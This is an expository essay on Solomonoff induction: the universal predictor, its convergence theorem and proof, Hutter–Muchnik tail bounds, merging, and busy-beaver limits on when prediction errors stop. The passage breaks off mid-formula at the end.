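# Solomonoff induction's guarantee of eventual correctness, and how wrong its worst-predicted instances can be

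## What is Solomonoff induction, and what would it mean for it to be correct?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next item in a stream of data. It takes every explanation of the data that a computer program can express, gives simpler ones more weight, and averages their predictions using those weights. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. In 1978 he proved the theorem that gives the method its appeal: whatever computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

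The theorem guarantees with probability 1 that the predictions eventually become correct, but it doesn't limit how long this takes, and on some streams of data they can stay bad for a long time. Someone running one copy of the method can probably ignore such streams, but someone running a million copies, each on different data, will probably encounter a few. So one can be quite sure that each copy will end up right and still have no idea how wrong the worst copy is today.

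### The prediction task

A predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time. Before each bit arrives, the predictor has the whole string so far, x, and gives a probability that the next bit is 1. Using bit sequences loses little generality. Other data can be encoded as bits, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification, curve fitting and most other inductive problems can be recast as sequence prediction with little change.

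A probability measure μ describes the process behind the data. For every finite binary string x, μ(x) is the probability that the data begin with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because the next symbol after x must be 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 after x is then μ(x1)/μ(x). A fair coin gives every string of length n the probability 2^−n. A source that emits only zeros gives probability 1 to every string of zeros and probability 0 to any string containing a 1. Both measures are computable, which means a program can calculate μ(x) for any x to any desired precision.

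Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. Solomonoff's method ends up close to certainty on the even positions and close to 1/2 on the odd ones. This counts as success because the target is always the probability under the true source μ. For a coin-tossing source, that probability is always 1/2, so a predictor that gives 1/2 makes no mistake, even though it can't guess the tosses better than chance.

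### Simplicity, counted in bits

Solomonoff induction weighs explanations by simplicity, which it measures by program length. Given a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, the Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very small K, since its program needs little more than an instruction to print 0 repeatedly and the count 1,000,000. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

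The same definition works for sources. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so it is small for the fair coin and large for a source whose rule contains a long table of arbitrary numbers. (Programs here have to satisfy a technical condition, that no program is the beginning of another. It ensures that the weights 2^−K add up to at most 1.)

The choice of universal computer looks like a serious problem here. In their 1970 survey, *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts*, Zvonkin and Levin give the standard reply, which they credit to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff, that switching computers changes K by at most a constant. This constant is roughly the length of a translator between the two computers and is the same for all objects, but it can be large. For any string, however irregular, some contrived universal computer has the string built in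 and prints it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a philosophical nuisance confined to pathological machines. Still, the simplicity of the true source is undefined until someone picks a machine.

### Mixing explanations: an example

Suppose for now that there are only three candidate sources. One emits only zeros, one alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and one is a fair coin. Give them weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted sum of their probabilities:

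ξ(x) = 1/2 · zeros(x) + 1/4 · alternating(x) + 1/4 · coin(x)

The probability it gives to a 0 after x is ξ(x0)/ξ(x). We can get the same number by updating the weights. After each bit, we multiply each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the bit, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the data begin 0, 0, 1.

| Data so far | Weight of all zeros | Weight of alternating | Weight of fair coin | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 |
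|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 (0.875) |
| 0 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 (0.643) |
| 00 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 (0.944) |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose the fair coin was the true source. After two zeros, the mixture gave another zero a probability of 94%, when the true probability was 50%. After the next bit, its prediction was exactly right, and it stays exactly right from then on. The large error at the second step involved no mistake in reasoning. The all-zeros source always starts with two zeros, and a fair coin does so a quarter of the time.

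Log loss is the usual score for such predictions. At each step, it is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The mixture gave the string 001 a probability of 7/8 · 9/14 · 1/18 = 1/32, for a total loss of 5 bits. The coin, which was the true source, gave it 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. The difference of 2 bits equals −log2 of the coin's initial weight of 1/4.

This is no accident. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every string x

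ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x),

where w is the weight that the mixture gave to μ at the start. This property is dominance. Take logarithms and it follows that the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of the true source by more than −log2 w bits, on any string of any length. The guarantees for Solomonoff induction all start from this inequality.

### The universal predictor M

Solomonoff induction uses the same procedure but widens the list of candidates to include everything computable. The resulting mixture is the universal predictor M, which can be defined in two ways.

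In the first, take a universal computer that reads its input bit by bit and prints output that it cannot take back. Feed it the results of fair coin tosses as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up at the start of the tosses with probability 2^−ℓ, so

M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over the programs p whose output begins with x,

counting only programs that would no longer produce x if one removed their last bit, so that no program counts twice. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, a restatement from 2008, uses this definition. Nobody has to put a preference for simplicity into it by hand. Short programs dominate the sum because random tosses hit them more often, and each extra bit halves a program's share.

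The second definition is the Bayesian one:

M(x) = sum of 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) over all candidate sources ν.

The two definitions are equivalent, even though the programs in the first are all deterministic and the second includes random sources such as coins. A deterministic program can get randomness from its input. For example, one short program copies the rest of its input to the output, and since that input consists of coin tosses, the program acts as a fair coin. Rathmanner and Hutter state that the equivalence holds up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a sharper version, in which varying the universal machine in the first definition yields exactly the same family of functions as varying the (computable) weights in the second.

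The candidates ν in the second definition are the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is like a measure except that ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x). The difference is the probability that the machine prints x and then never prints another bit. A semimeasure is lower-semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that approach ν(x), even if no one can tell how far a given estimate is from ν(x).

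Theorists use this class because a program can list all lower-semicomputable semimeasures, whereas no program can list exactly the computable measures. This also makes M a member of the class it mixes. M's predictions are not computable, and Sterkenburg traces the argument for this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it correctly.

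Solomonoff disliked the missing probability, so he rescaled M to make the probabilities of the two possible next bits always sum to one. According to Gács and Vitányi, he defended this practice in a long technical argument with Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay. The convergence theorem holds either way, but the error bound is smaller with the rescaling.

Dominance holds in every version. If μ is the true source and w its prior weight in the mixture, about 2^−K(μ), then M(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every x. If the source has a 100-bit program, M's total log loss exceeds the source's by at most about 100 bits, however long the stream is.

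### Where it came from, and the claim that it solves induction

Solomonoff had studied at the University of Chicago, where Rudolf Carnap was building a logic of induction. Solomonoff wanted to replace it with a fully general theory. He published a technical report in November 1960. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) set out four models of induction and warned that "Few rigorous results are presented". The complexity measure was a by-product of his work on induction. Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at it independently around 1963–64, through his interest in information and randomness. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, write that Solomonoff's work went almost unnoticed until Kolmogorov referred to it.

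Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous. According to Gács and Vitányi, he had trouble digesting the informal parts of Solomonoff's papers and built his own framework, in which he showed that M dominates every lower-semicomputable semimeasure. His dissertation, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach* (2010), calls M "universal probability". Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem relies on this dominance result.

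Some advocates of Solomonoff induction think it answers David Hume's question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past, which philosophers have debated ever since. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, thanks to Solomonoff, one can argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". They argue that the method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, prefers simple ones, provably converges, and makes no assumption about how the future resembles the past except that the source of the data is computable.

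Sterkenburg's chapter, the current critical survey, accepts the theorems but doubts how much they deliver. They rest on the assumption that the source is computable, which is a claim about the world and hard to assess. Rathmanner and Hutter reply in effect that every physical system we know of is computable; Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's quip that nature, so far as he knew, is under no such restriction. The theory also leaves open the choice of machine. Finally, nobody can run the method itself, so Sterkenburg concludes that the theory has really shown that there can be no universal prediction method.

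His remark about simplicity matters most for the question of correctness. The convergence proof uses only dominance, so any mixture that gives the true source some positive weight has the same guarantee, even one that favours complicated sources for no reason. Simplicity only affects how large that weight, w, is, and so how much error the method may accumulate before its predictions become accurate. I think he is right about this, at least as far as eventual correctness goes. A defender of Occam's razor would have to appeal to the short run, where the theorem is weak.

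### Four things that "correct" could mean

People slide easily between several promises when they call a predictor correct.

The most ambitious standard of correctness is to be **right on every sequence**. No predictor, computable or not, can meet it, because for each predictor there is a sequence in which it gives every bit a probability of at most 1/2. A weaker standard is that M converges on every sequence on which at least one of its candidates does. Sterkenburg notes that M does not meet this standard either, and that for any two versions of M there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other.

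The next sense of correctness is being **right with probability 1 under the true source**, or almost surely. This means that the gap between M's probability for the next bit and μ's shrinks to zero on all data streams except a set to which μ gives probability zero. A fair coin that lands on 0 forever is one of the exceptions. Every finite run of k zeros has a positive probability, 2^−k, but the endless run has probability zero. On that stream, M's probability for another zero would approach 1, while the coin's would stay at 1/2. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that this is usually the strongest guarantee available for random sources. If the source is deterministic, the exceptions cannot occur, because the only sequence it can produce has probability 1.

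One might also want the predictor to be **right after a known time**, meaning that every prediction after some step T, fixed in advance, is within, say, one percentage point of the true probability. A bound on the total error over an endless run doesn't provide such a T. For example, a source might emit a million zeros and then start tossing a fair coin. Its program is short, and its first million bits match those of a source that emits only zeros. On the next bit, M still gives nearly all its probability to 0, although the true probability is 1/2.

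Last, a predictor could be **right for every one of many instances at once**. An instance is one running copy of the predictor with its own stream of data. If N instances run side by side, the worst-predicted instance at each step is the one whose prediction is furthest from the true probability.

The convergence theorem directly guarantees only convergence with probability 1 under the true source. For a fixed number of instances, this implies that all of them eventually converge, because each has probability zero of failing to converge, and the probability that any of finitely many fails is therefore also zero. It does not imply that they are all close to the truth at the same step, and the three-candidate example shows why.

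If 1,024 instances each run that mixture on a separate fair coin, then after ten tosses an average of 1,022 have data that rule out both deterministic candidates, and they predict exactly 1/2. On average, one instance has received ten zeros, and it gives another zero a probability of 4097/4098, about 0.9998. Also on average, one has received 0101010101, and its prediction is almost as far from the correct 1/2. A single instance would have a 1 in 512 chance of receiving one of these two sequences.

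Each instance is less likely to be badly wrong after more tosses, but running more instances makes it more likely that at least one is. After twenty tosses, about two in a million instances are still badly wrong. After thirty, a million instances are very probably all exactly right, and it would take about half a billion to expect one bad one. M's errors do not disappear as regularly, because M mixes infinitely many candidates. At any stage, a stretch of coin tosses can start to look like the output of some simple program, although this becomes less and less probable.

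## What exactly does the convergence theorem guarantee?

A stretch of coin tosses can mislead M at any stage, but M's expected total error over an endless stream is finite, and a short formula gives a ceiling for it. Take the gap at each step between M's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability. Square the gaps, add them up over all steps, and average the total over the streams that the true source μ could produce, weighting each stream by its probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the result is at most

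½ ln(1/w),

where ln is the natural logarithm and w is the prior weight of the true source. Since w is about 2^−K(μ), the ceiling is about 0.35 times the length in bits of the source's shortest program.

### The proof

In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter (2000) sets out the proof for binary data, using the rescaled M. Rescaling can only raise the probability that M gives to a string, so dominance still holds.

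Start from dominance, M(x) ≥ w · μ(x). Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives, for every string x,

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The average of the left-hand side over all strings of length n, weighted by μ(x), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M from μ over the first n bits. It measures how much M's average log loss exceeds the true source's, in nats (1 nat = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits). Every value being averaged is at most ln(1/w), so the divergence is also at most ln(1/w) for every n.

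The next step splits the total over time. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. The divergence over n bits is therefore the sum of n expected one-step divergences. If μ gives the next bit a probability y of being 1, and M gives it z, the divergence at that step is

d = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

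This is zero if z = y and positive otherwise, so a good step can never cancel a bad one.

What remains is to get from divergence to squared error, using the inequality

2(y − z)² ≤ d.

Hutter cites this inequality as well known, and it can be checked by comparing derivatives. Both sides are zero at z = y. As z varies with y fixed, the left side changes at the rate 4(z − y) and the right side at the rate (z − y)/(z(1 − z)). Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the right side grows at least as fast as the left as z moves away from y in either direction.

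So twice the expected sum of squared errors is at most the total divergence, which is at most ln(1/w). Because the terms are non-negative and this bound is the same for every n, the bound also holds for the infinite sequence.

In the earlier mixture of three candidates, the fair coin had a weight of 1/4, so the bound on the expected total squared error is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. The actual value is about 0.35. The whole gap comes from replacing divergence with squared error. Dominance adds nothing to it, because once the tosses have ruled out both deterministic candidates, the mixture's probability for the data is exactly a quarter of the coin's, and the expected total divergence approaches ln 4.

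For larger alphabets, *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives an upper bound of ln(1/w), without the ½. The paper sums the squared error over all symbols. With two symbols, this counts the same gap twice, so the two bounds agree.

### Why a finite sum forces convergence

The sum of squared errors is finite with probability 1. If it were infinite on a set of streams with positive probability, its average would also be infinite, which contradicts the theorem. For the sum to be finite, the errors must shrink to zero, because errors that kept returning to 0.1 would each add 0.01 and make the sum infinite. So M's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

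A predictor's expected error at step t can shrink to zero even if the predictor is badly wrong infinitely often. Suppose it is badly wrong at step t with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps. Its expected error goes to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 it is badly wrong infinitely often. Solomonoff proved a stronger property than expected error shrinking to zero, which Hutter calls convergence "in mean sum" in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*.

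The bound on the expected sum of squared errors also limits how often M can be wrong by a given amount. Each step with an error of at least ε adds at least ε² to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most ln(1/w)/(2ε²). For a source with a 100-bit program and a weight of exactly 2^−100, ln(1/w) is about 69.3, so the expected sum is at most about 34.7. Over the whole endless stream, the expected number of errors is then at most about 139 for errors of 0.5 or more, about 3,470 for errors of 0.1 or more, and about 347,000 for errors of 0.01 or more.

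Squaring makes the theorem lenient towards small errors. An error of exactly 1/t at every step t has a squared sum of about 1.64, even though the errors themselves add up to infinity. Hutter pointed out in 2000 that this left a hole for anyone who has to guess the bits. Let a predictor guess at random, choosing 1 with the probability that it gives to a 1. As far as the squared-error bound goes, someone who knew μ might make finitely many wrong guesses in expectation while M's guesses went wrong infinitely often. Hutter closed the hole. If guessing with μ leads to E expected mistakes over some number of steps, guessing with M leads to at most

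H + √(2EH)

more, where H is the divergence and so at most ln(1/w). For the 100-bit source and E = 100,000, that is at most about 3,800 additional mistakes. With somewhat larger constants, Hutter extends the result from mistakes to any loss between 0 and 1, provided that the decisions don't influence the data.

### Deterministic sources

If the source can produce only one sequence, no averaging is needed. The source gives every prefix of the sequence a probability of 1, so by dominance M gives each prefix a probability of at least w. That probability is the product of the probabilities p that M gave to the correct bits. Since 1 − p is at most ln(1/p), the errors 1 − p, without squaring, add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, restate this as an upper bound of k ln 2, plus a constant,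 for a sequence with a k-bit program. For a 100-bit program, k ln 2 is about 69.3.

Someone who always guesses the bit that M considers more likely will guess wrong at most 100 times in total, an even simpler count that Leike (2016) derives by halving in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. When a guess is wrong, M gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so M's probability for the data so far drops by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and never falls below 2^−100, so this can happen at most 100 times.

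### What holds on every sequence

The earlier log-loss bound of about K(μ) bits needs no averaging, so it holds on every sequence, whether or not μ generated it. Sterkenburg reads this as a claim of optimality, meaning that for any computable predictor, M's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant, whatever the sequence.

The bound on log loss holds on every stream and assumes nothing about the source, but unlike convergence with probability 1, it doesn't force M's predictions towards those of μ. For example, if μ is a fair coin and the stream is endless zeros, one of the coin's exceptional streams, the three-candidate mixture's total loss stays below 1 bit for ever, while the coin loses 1 bit at every step. The mixture easily satisfies the bound, although its predictions never come to agree with the coin's.

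On a single stream, M's log loss at a given step can be larger or smaller than the source's, and gains can offset losses. The difference becomes a divergence, which is never negative, only when averaged over the possible next bits using the true probabilities. Because of this averaging, the proof does not cover every stream. The streams it leaves out have total probability zero, but they need not look odd. Hutter and Muchnik found that for some versions of M they include streams that pass every computable test of randomness.

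### A bound for unlucky streams

The average alone does not rule out rare streams with very large total error. For example, it allows a one-in-a-million chance that a stream from the 100-bit source has a squared-error sum of 34.7 million, enough for about 3.5 billion errors of 0.1.

Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, rule this out. In place of the squared error they use the squared Hellinger distance h, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

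h = (√z − √y)² + (√(1 − z) − √(1 − y))².

For binary data h is never smaller than the squared error (y − z)², by one of the standard inequalities that Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, list. A limit on the sum of h is therefore also a limit on the sum of squared errors. Hutter and Muchnik prove that

average of exp(½ · sum of h) ≤ 1/√w.

Because of the exponential, a stream with a large sum of h weighs enormously in the average, so such streams have to be rare. On a stream where the sum reaches ln(1/w) + c, the exponential is at least e^(c/2) times the ceiling on its own average. A non-negative quantity can be that far above its average only with a probability of at most e^(−c/2). Hence

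probability that the sum of h is at least ln(1/w) + c ≤ e^(−c/2).

The proof borrows a trick from Vladimir Vovk, which is to invent a predictor R that lies between μ and M. At each step, R gives each possible bit a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities from μ and M. The two geometric means add up to 1 − h/2, which is at most e^(−h/2). To make them sum to one, R has to scale them up by a factor of at least e^(h/2). Multiplying over all the bits of a string x, and then using dominance, gives

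R(x) ≥ √(μ(x) · M(x)) · exp(½ · sum of h) ≥ √w · μ(x) · exp(½ · sum of h).

When we add this up over all strings of length n, the left side is 1, since R is a probability measure, and the right side is √w times the average of exp(½ · sum of h). Dividing by √w finishes the proof.

The table compares the two approaches for the 100-bit source. Each entry is an upper limit on the number of steps with an error of 0.1 or more, and the first column gives the maximum probability that a stream exceeds that limit.

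| Chance of exceeding the ceiling | Ceiling from the average alone | Ceiling from Hutter and Muchnik's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35,000 | 7,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 million | 8,300 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 billion | 9,700 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.5 trillion | 11,100 |

Making the allowed probability of failure a thousand times smaller multiplies the ceiling by a thousand if we use the average alone, but adds only about 1,400 steps if we use the exponential bound. Anyone who runs a million instances will probably meet a one-in-a-million stream, and at that probability only the last column is of much use.

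Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, call the bound essentially unimprovable. They also looked for a similar bound on the total divergence, and the best they could prove is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most

e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

For the 100-bit source and a one-in-a-million δ, this is about 3,560, compared with about 97 for the sum of h. Most of the growth as δ shrinks is unavoidable, as they show with a mixture of only two candidates, a fair coin and a source that emits only ones. Suppose the coin is the true source and produces n ones in a row, which has probability 2^−n. The mixture then gives the next bit a probability of order 2^−n of being 0, although the true probability is 1/2. The divergence at that step is roughly proportional to n, so the total over the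 run grows like n². On the same run, the Hellinger distance never exceeds 0.59 per step, and its total grows only like n.

Which of the two measures to use depends on whether the loss from any one prediction has a limit. If it does, the tight bound applies. For someone who bets at odds set by M and can lose without limit when something "impossible" happens, only the loose bound applies.

### Differences and ratios

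These results concern the difference between M's probability and the true one, so they can allow large relative errors when probabilities are very small. If an event has a true probability of 1 in a million and M gives it 1 in 1,000, the difference is less than 0.001, but M's probability is a thousand times too high.

Péter Gács first proved that, with probability 1, the ratio of M's probability to the true probability also tends to 1 for the bit that actually occurs at each step. Hutter gives an elementary proof using the Hellinger distance. The squared difference between the square root of this ratio and 1, averaged over the next bit, is at most h. The expected sum of h is at most ln(1/w), so the differences shrink to zero for the same reason as before.

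For bits that don't occur, the ratio can grow without limit. In Hutter's example, the true source emits a 1 at step t with probability 1/(2t³), and the probability that it never emits a 1 is about 0.45. If a mixture starts with equal weight on this source and a second source that emits a 1 with probability 1/(2t²), the second still has about 44% of the weight after a long run of zeros, because both sources give zeros similar probabilities. At step 1,000 the mixture's probability for a 1 is about 440 times too high, and at step 1,000,000 it is about 440,000 times too high. The difference between the mixture's probability and the true one still goes to zero.

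The same happens with M itself. A program that prints zeros until step n and then a 1 only has to specify n, so M gives a 1 at step n a probability of about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. K(n) is at most about 2 log2 n. Hutter and Muchnik conclude from this that on the stream of zeros, the ratio of M's probability for a 1 to the true probability grows at least in proportion to n. M can overestimate the chance of something that never happens by an ever larger factor. This is harmless when the loss is bounded, because then only the difference between the two probabilities matters.

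### Whole futures

The proof also works for predictions of the next m bits, for any fixed m. The divergence over those m bits is a sum of m one-step divergences, and adding this up over all starting points counts each step at most m times, so the bound rises at most m-fold. For the 100-bit source, the expected sum of squared errors in predicting any event that the next ten bits determine is at most about 347.

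This argument fails for questions about the endless future, such as whether a 1 will ever occur again, and convergence on the next bit doesn't answer them. For example, after n zeros and no ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of 1/(n + 2) of being a 1, which converges to the truth if the source emits only zeros. But the rule's probability that the next m bits are all zeros is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which goes to zero as m grows. So even after a billion zeros, the rule gives a probability of zero to the true statement that no 1 will ever come.

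David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this can't happen under a condition called absolute continuity. A measure μ is absolutely continuous with respect to another if every event with probability zero under the other also has probability zero under μ. The theorem uses total variation distance, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities two measures give to the same event. Under absolute continuity, the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the entire future, given the data so far, tends to zero with probability 1 under μ. This is called merging.

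M meets the condition because dominance extends from strings to all events. M's probability for an event is at least w times the true probability, so it can be zero only if the true probability is zero. Leike concludes that M merges with every computable measure. When the all-zeros source generates the stream, M's probability that a 1 will never appear tends to 1. The three-candidate mixture already puts this probability at 8/9 after two zeros.

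The reason is that the ratio μ(x)/M(x) converges to a positive limit with probability 1 as the data x grow longer. If appending a continuation y to x barely changes the ratio, then μ and M give y nearly the same probability, given x. Once the ratio has settled, this is true of almost all continuations, however long.

Sterkenburg derives next-bit convergence directly from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, without using Solomonoff's sum. This proof is shorter, but the theorem concerns only the limit and does not bound the errors along the way.

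*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls the condition restrictive and notes that the theorem guarantees nothing without it. For M, the condition fails even on a coin whose probability r of heads is an incomputable number. The long-run frequency of heads is then r with probability 1, but M gives that event a probability of zero, however many tosses it has seen. M does much better at predicting the next toss, because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to r. Leike shows that these predictions are close to the truth at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Using another predictor would not fix the failure to merge, since Daniil Ryabko has shown that no predictor merges with every possible coin.

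### When only part of the data follows a rule

The K(μ) in all these bounds is the complexity of the whole source, including the parts that nobody wants to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but the stream contains the films as well as the labels, and any realistic source of films is very complicated, so the bound on the total error is enormous. If the choice of films follows no computable process, the theorem gives no bound.

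Learning even very simple rules is then hard to guarantee. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a stream in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that M without rescaling can fail to learn this pattern, although the rescaled version learns it and every other computable pattern of this kind.

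Bauwens and Kuznetsov work out how quickly the rescaled version learns. The sum of its squared errors on the bits that the pattern fixes is finite, but their bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. Solomonoff's bound grows only in proportion to the length of the source's program. For some patterns the sum of the unsquared errors is unbounded, and can reach the order of log N/(log log N)² within N bits. For labelling rules that run within a fixed time limit, such as one for the films, they prove a much smaller bound on the sum of squared errors, roughly the cube of the program's length. They don't know whether the exponential bound for general patterns can be lowered similarly.

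## If the errors are limited in number, when do they stop?

If a deterministic source has a 100-bit program, someone predicting with M will guess wrong at most 100 times, but the bound doesn't determine when. The wrong guesses may all come early, or one may come after a trillion right ones. This difficulty arises even with an endless stream of zeros, which is about the easiest sequence to predict.

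### Doubt on a stream of zeros

After n zeros, M predicts a 1 with probability 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. The probability is at least this high because a program that outputs n zeros and then a 1 only has to specify n. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves that it can't be much higher. The first 1 can appear at only one step, so M's probabilities for all the possible steps add up to at most 1. A program can approximate each of these probabilities from below. Levin showed that any weighting of the numbers with these two properties is at most 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

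K(n) goes up and down as n grows. A program for 2^100 needs only an instruction to take a power of 2 and the exponent 100, which takes 13 bits in a standard code. Fewer than one in 500 of the 100-bit numbers has a program shorter than 90 bits. So, ignoring the constant factor, M's probability for a 1 is about 1 in 8,000 after 2^100 zeros, but less than 1 in 10^27 after n zeros for most 100-bit values of n.

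Later peaks can also be higher than earlier ones. Let n be a tower of ten twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), which has far too many digits to write down. A program for n only has to include the height of the tower, 10, which takes 7 bits in the same code. If the instruction to build a tower is about as short as the one to take a power, M's probability for a 1 is about 1 in 128.

Hutter calls such n "magic numbers" and admits that the behaviour looks odd, since M gives doomsday a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a random day with a similarly large number. He doesn't think it absurd, because programmers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000, and the cells of an early embryo double in number at each division. Rathmanner and Hutter add that someone who has lost count of the observations would have to average over the possible values of n, which flattens the peaks by spreading the doubt over more steps,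 without removing it.

The constant factor depends on the choice of universal computer, and it can be large enough to outweigh these figures. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that on a suitably unusual machine, ten zeros followed by endless ones have a shorter program than endless zeros. M would then predict a 1 after ten zeros. The figure of 1 in 8,000 therefore depends on the machine, although K(n) rises and falls for very large n on every machine.

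M's probability that a 1 will ever appear shrinks much more slowly than its probability that the next bit is a 1, because there is always some simple number still to come. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, show for a similar case that this probability is at least about 2^−m(n), where m(n) is the lowest complexity of any number from n upwards. They note that m grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function.

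Doubt that the zeros will continue shrinks slowly as the run grows. For every number j, the number 2^j has a program only a few bits longer than that of j. So for each date j after n when the first 1 could appear, the date 2^j comes after 2^n and has nearly as much weight. Extending the run from n zeros to 2^n therefore reduces the remaining doubt by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every n.

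Confidence in a true rule doesn't have to rise steadily. Leike and Hutter consider computable streams of observations in which every raven is black. With the original M, the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1 but falls infinitely often along the way. This happens because some programs print exactly the data so far and then nothing more. They never print a non-black raven, so they count in favour of the rule until the next observation eliminates them. With Solomonoff's rescaling, the probability falls only finitely often.

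### A source that switches

When a source emits only zeros, M loses little by giving some probability to a 1. It can lose much more on a source that emits n zeros and then ones forever. The program for this source has to specify little besides n, so the source's complexity is K(n) plus a constant. At the switch, the true probability of a 1 is 1, but M's is about 2^−K(n). M therefore loses about K(n) bits at this one step, which is nearly all that dominance allows it to lose on this source over the entire stream. Dominance limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so the switch can come after a trillion zeros.

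If the source has a program of at most k bits, such an error can come after B(k − c) zeros. Here B(n) is the largest number that a program of at most n bits can output, and c is the constant number of bits needed for the instruction "zeros, then ones". B(k − c) can't have a program much shorter than k − c bits, because B(k − c) + 1 would then also have a program of at most k − c bits. So for large k, M gives another zero a probability close to 1 when the source switches to ones.

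B is a version of the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. He asked how many symbols a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with a given number of internal states can print before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. A common variant, BB, counts steps instead of symbols. In *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, Andreev (2017) uses program length in place of states. He notes that choosing the largest output or the longest running time then makes almost no difference, because each function lies between two copies of the other, shifted by a constant number of bits.

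BB(4) is 107, and BB(5) is 47,176,870. By 1990, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that runs for that many steps before halting. The proof that no halting five-state machine runs longer came only in 2024, according to *BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870* (2024). BB(6) is too large to write out in decimal even with a digit on every atom in the cosmos, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Searchers raised its lower bound twice in June 2025, nine days apart.

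B eventually exceeds every computable function. Let f be any computable function. A program that outputs f(k) + 1 needs the program for f, which has a fixed length, and a description of k, which takes about 2 log2 k bits, or about 20 bits for k = 1,000. For every large enough k, the whole program is shorter than k bits, so B(k) is at least f(k) + 1. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) stresses that Radó's version also stays ahead for every large enough k, since this rules out a computable function that is sometimes larger than the busy beaver function and sometimes smaller, however large k gets.

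It follows that no program can take k and return a step T(k) after which M's error stays below 1/2 for every source of at most k bits. Such a T(k) would have to be at least B(k − c) for all large k, and no computable function meets that bound.

For a particular k, a deadline exists because only finitely many programs of at most k bits compute a deterministic source, and M eventually stops making large errors on each source. But mathematicians may be unable to prove that a given deadline is late enough. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a Turing machine with 493 states that never halts, although a set of axioms stronger than the standard ones for mathematics can't prove this. Those axioms therefore can't prove any explicit upper limit on BB(493), because running the machine for that long would then prove that it never halts.

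One might hope to bound the errors still to come, using the data already seen. Hutter gives such a bound. After data x of length n, the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distance over the rest of the stream is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(n)) · ln 2, plus a constant,

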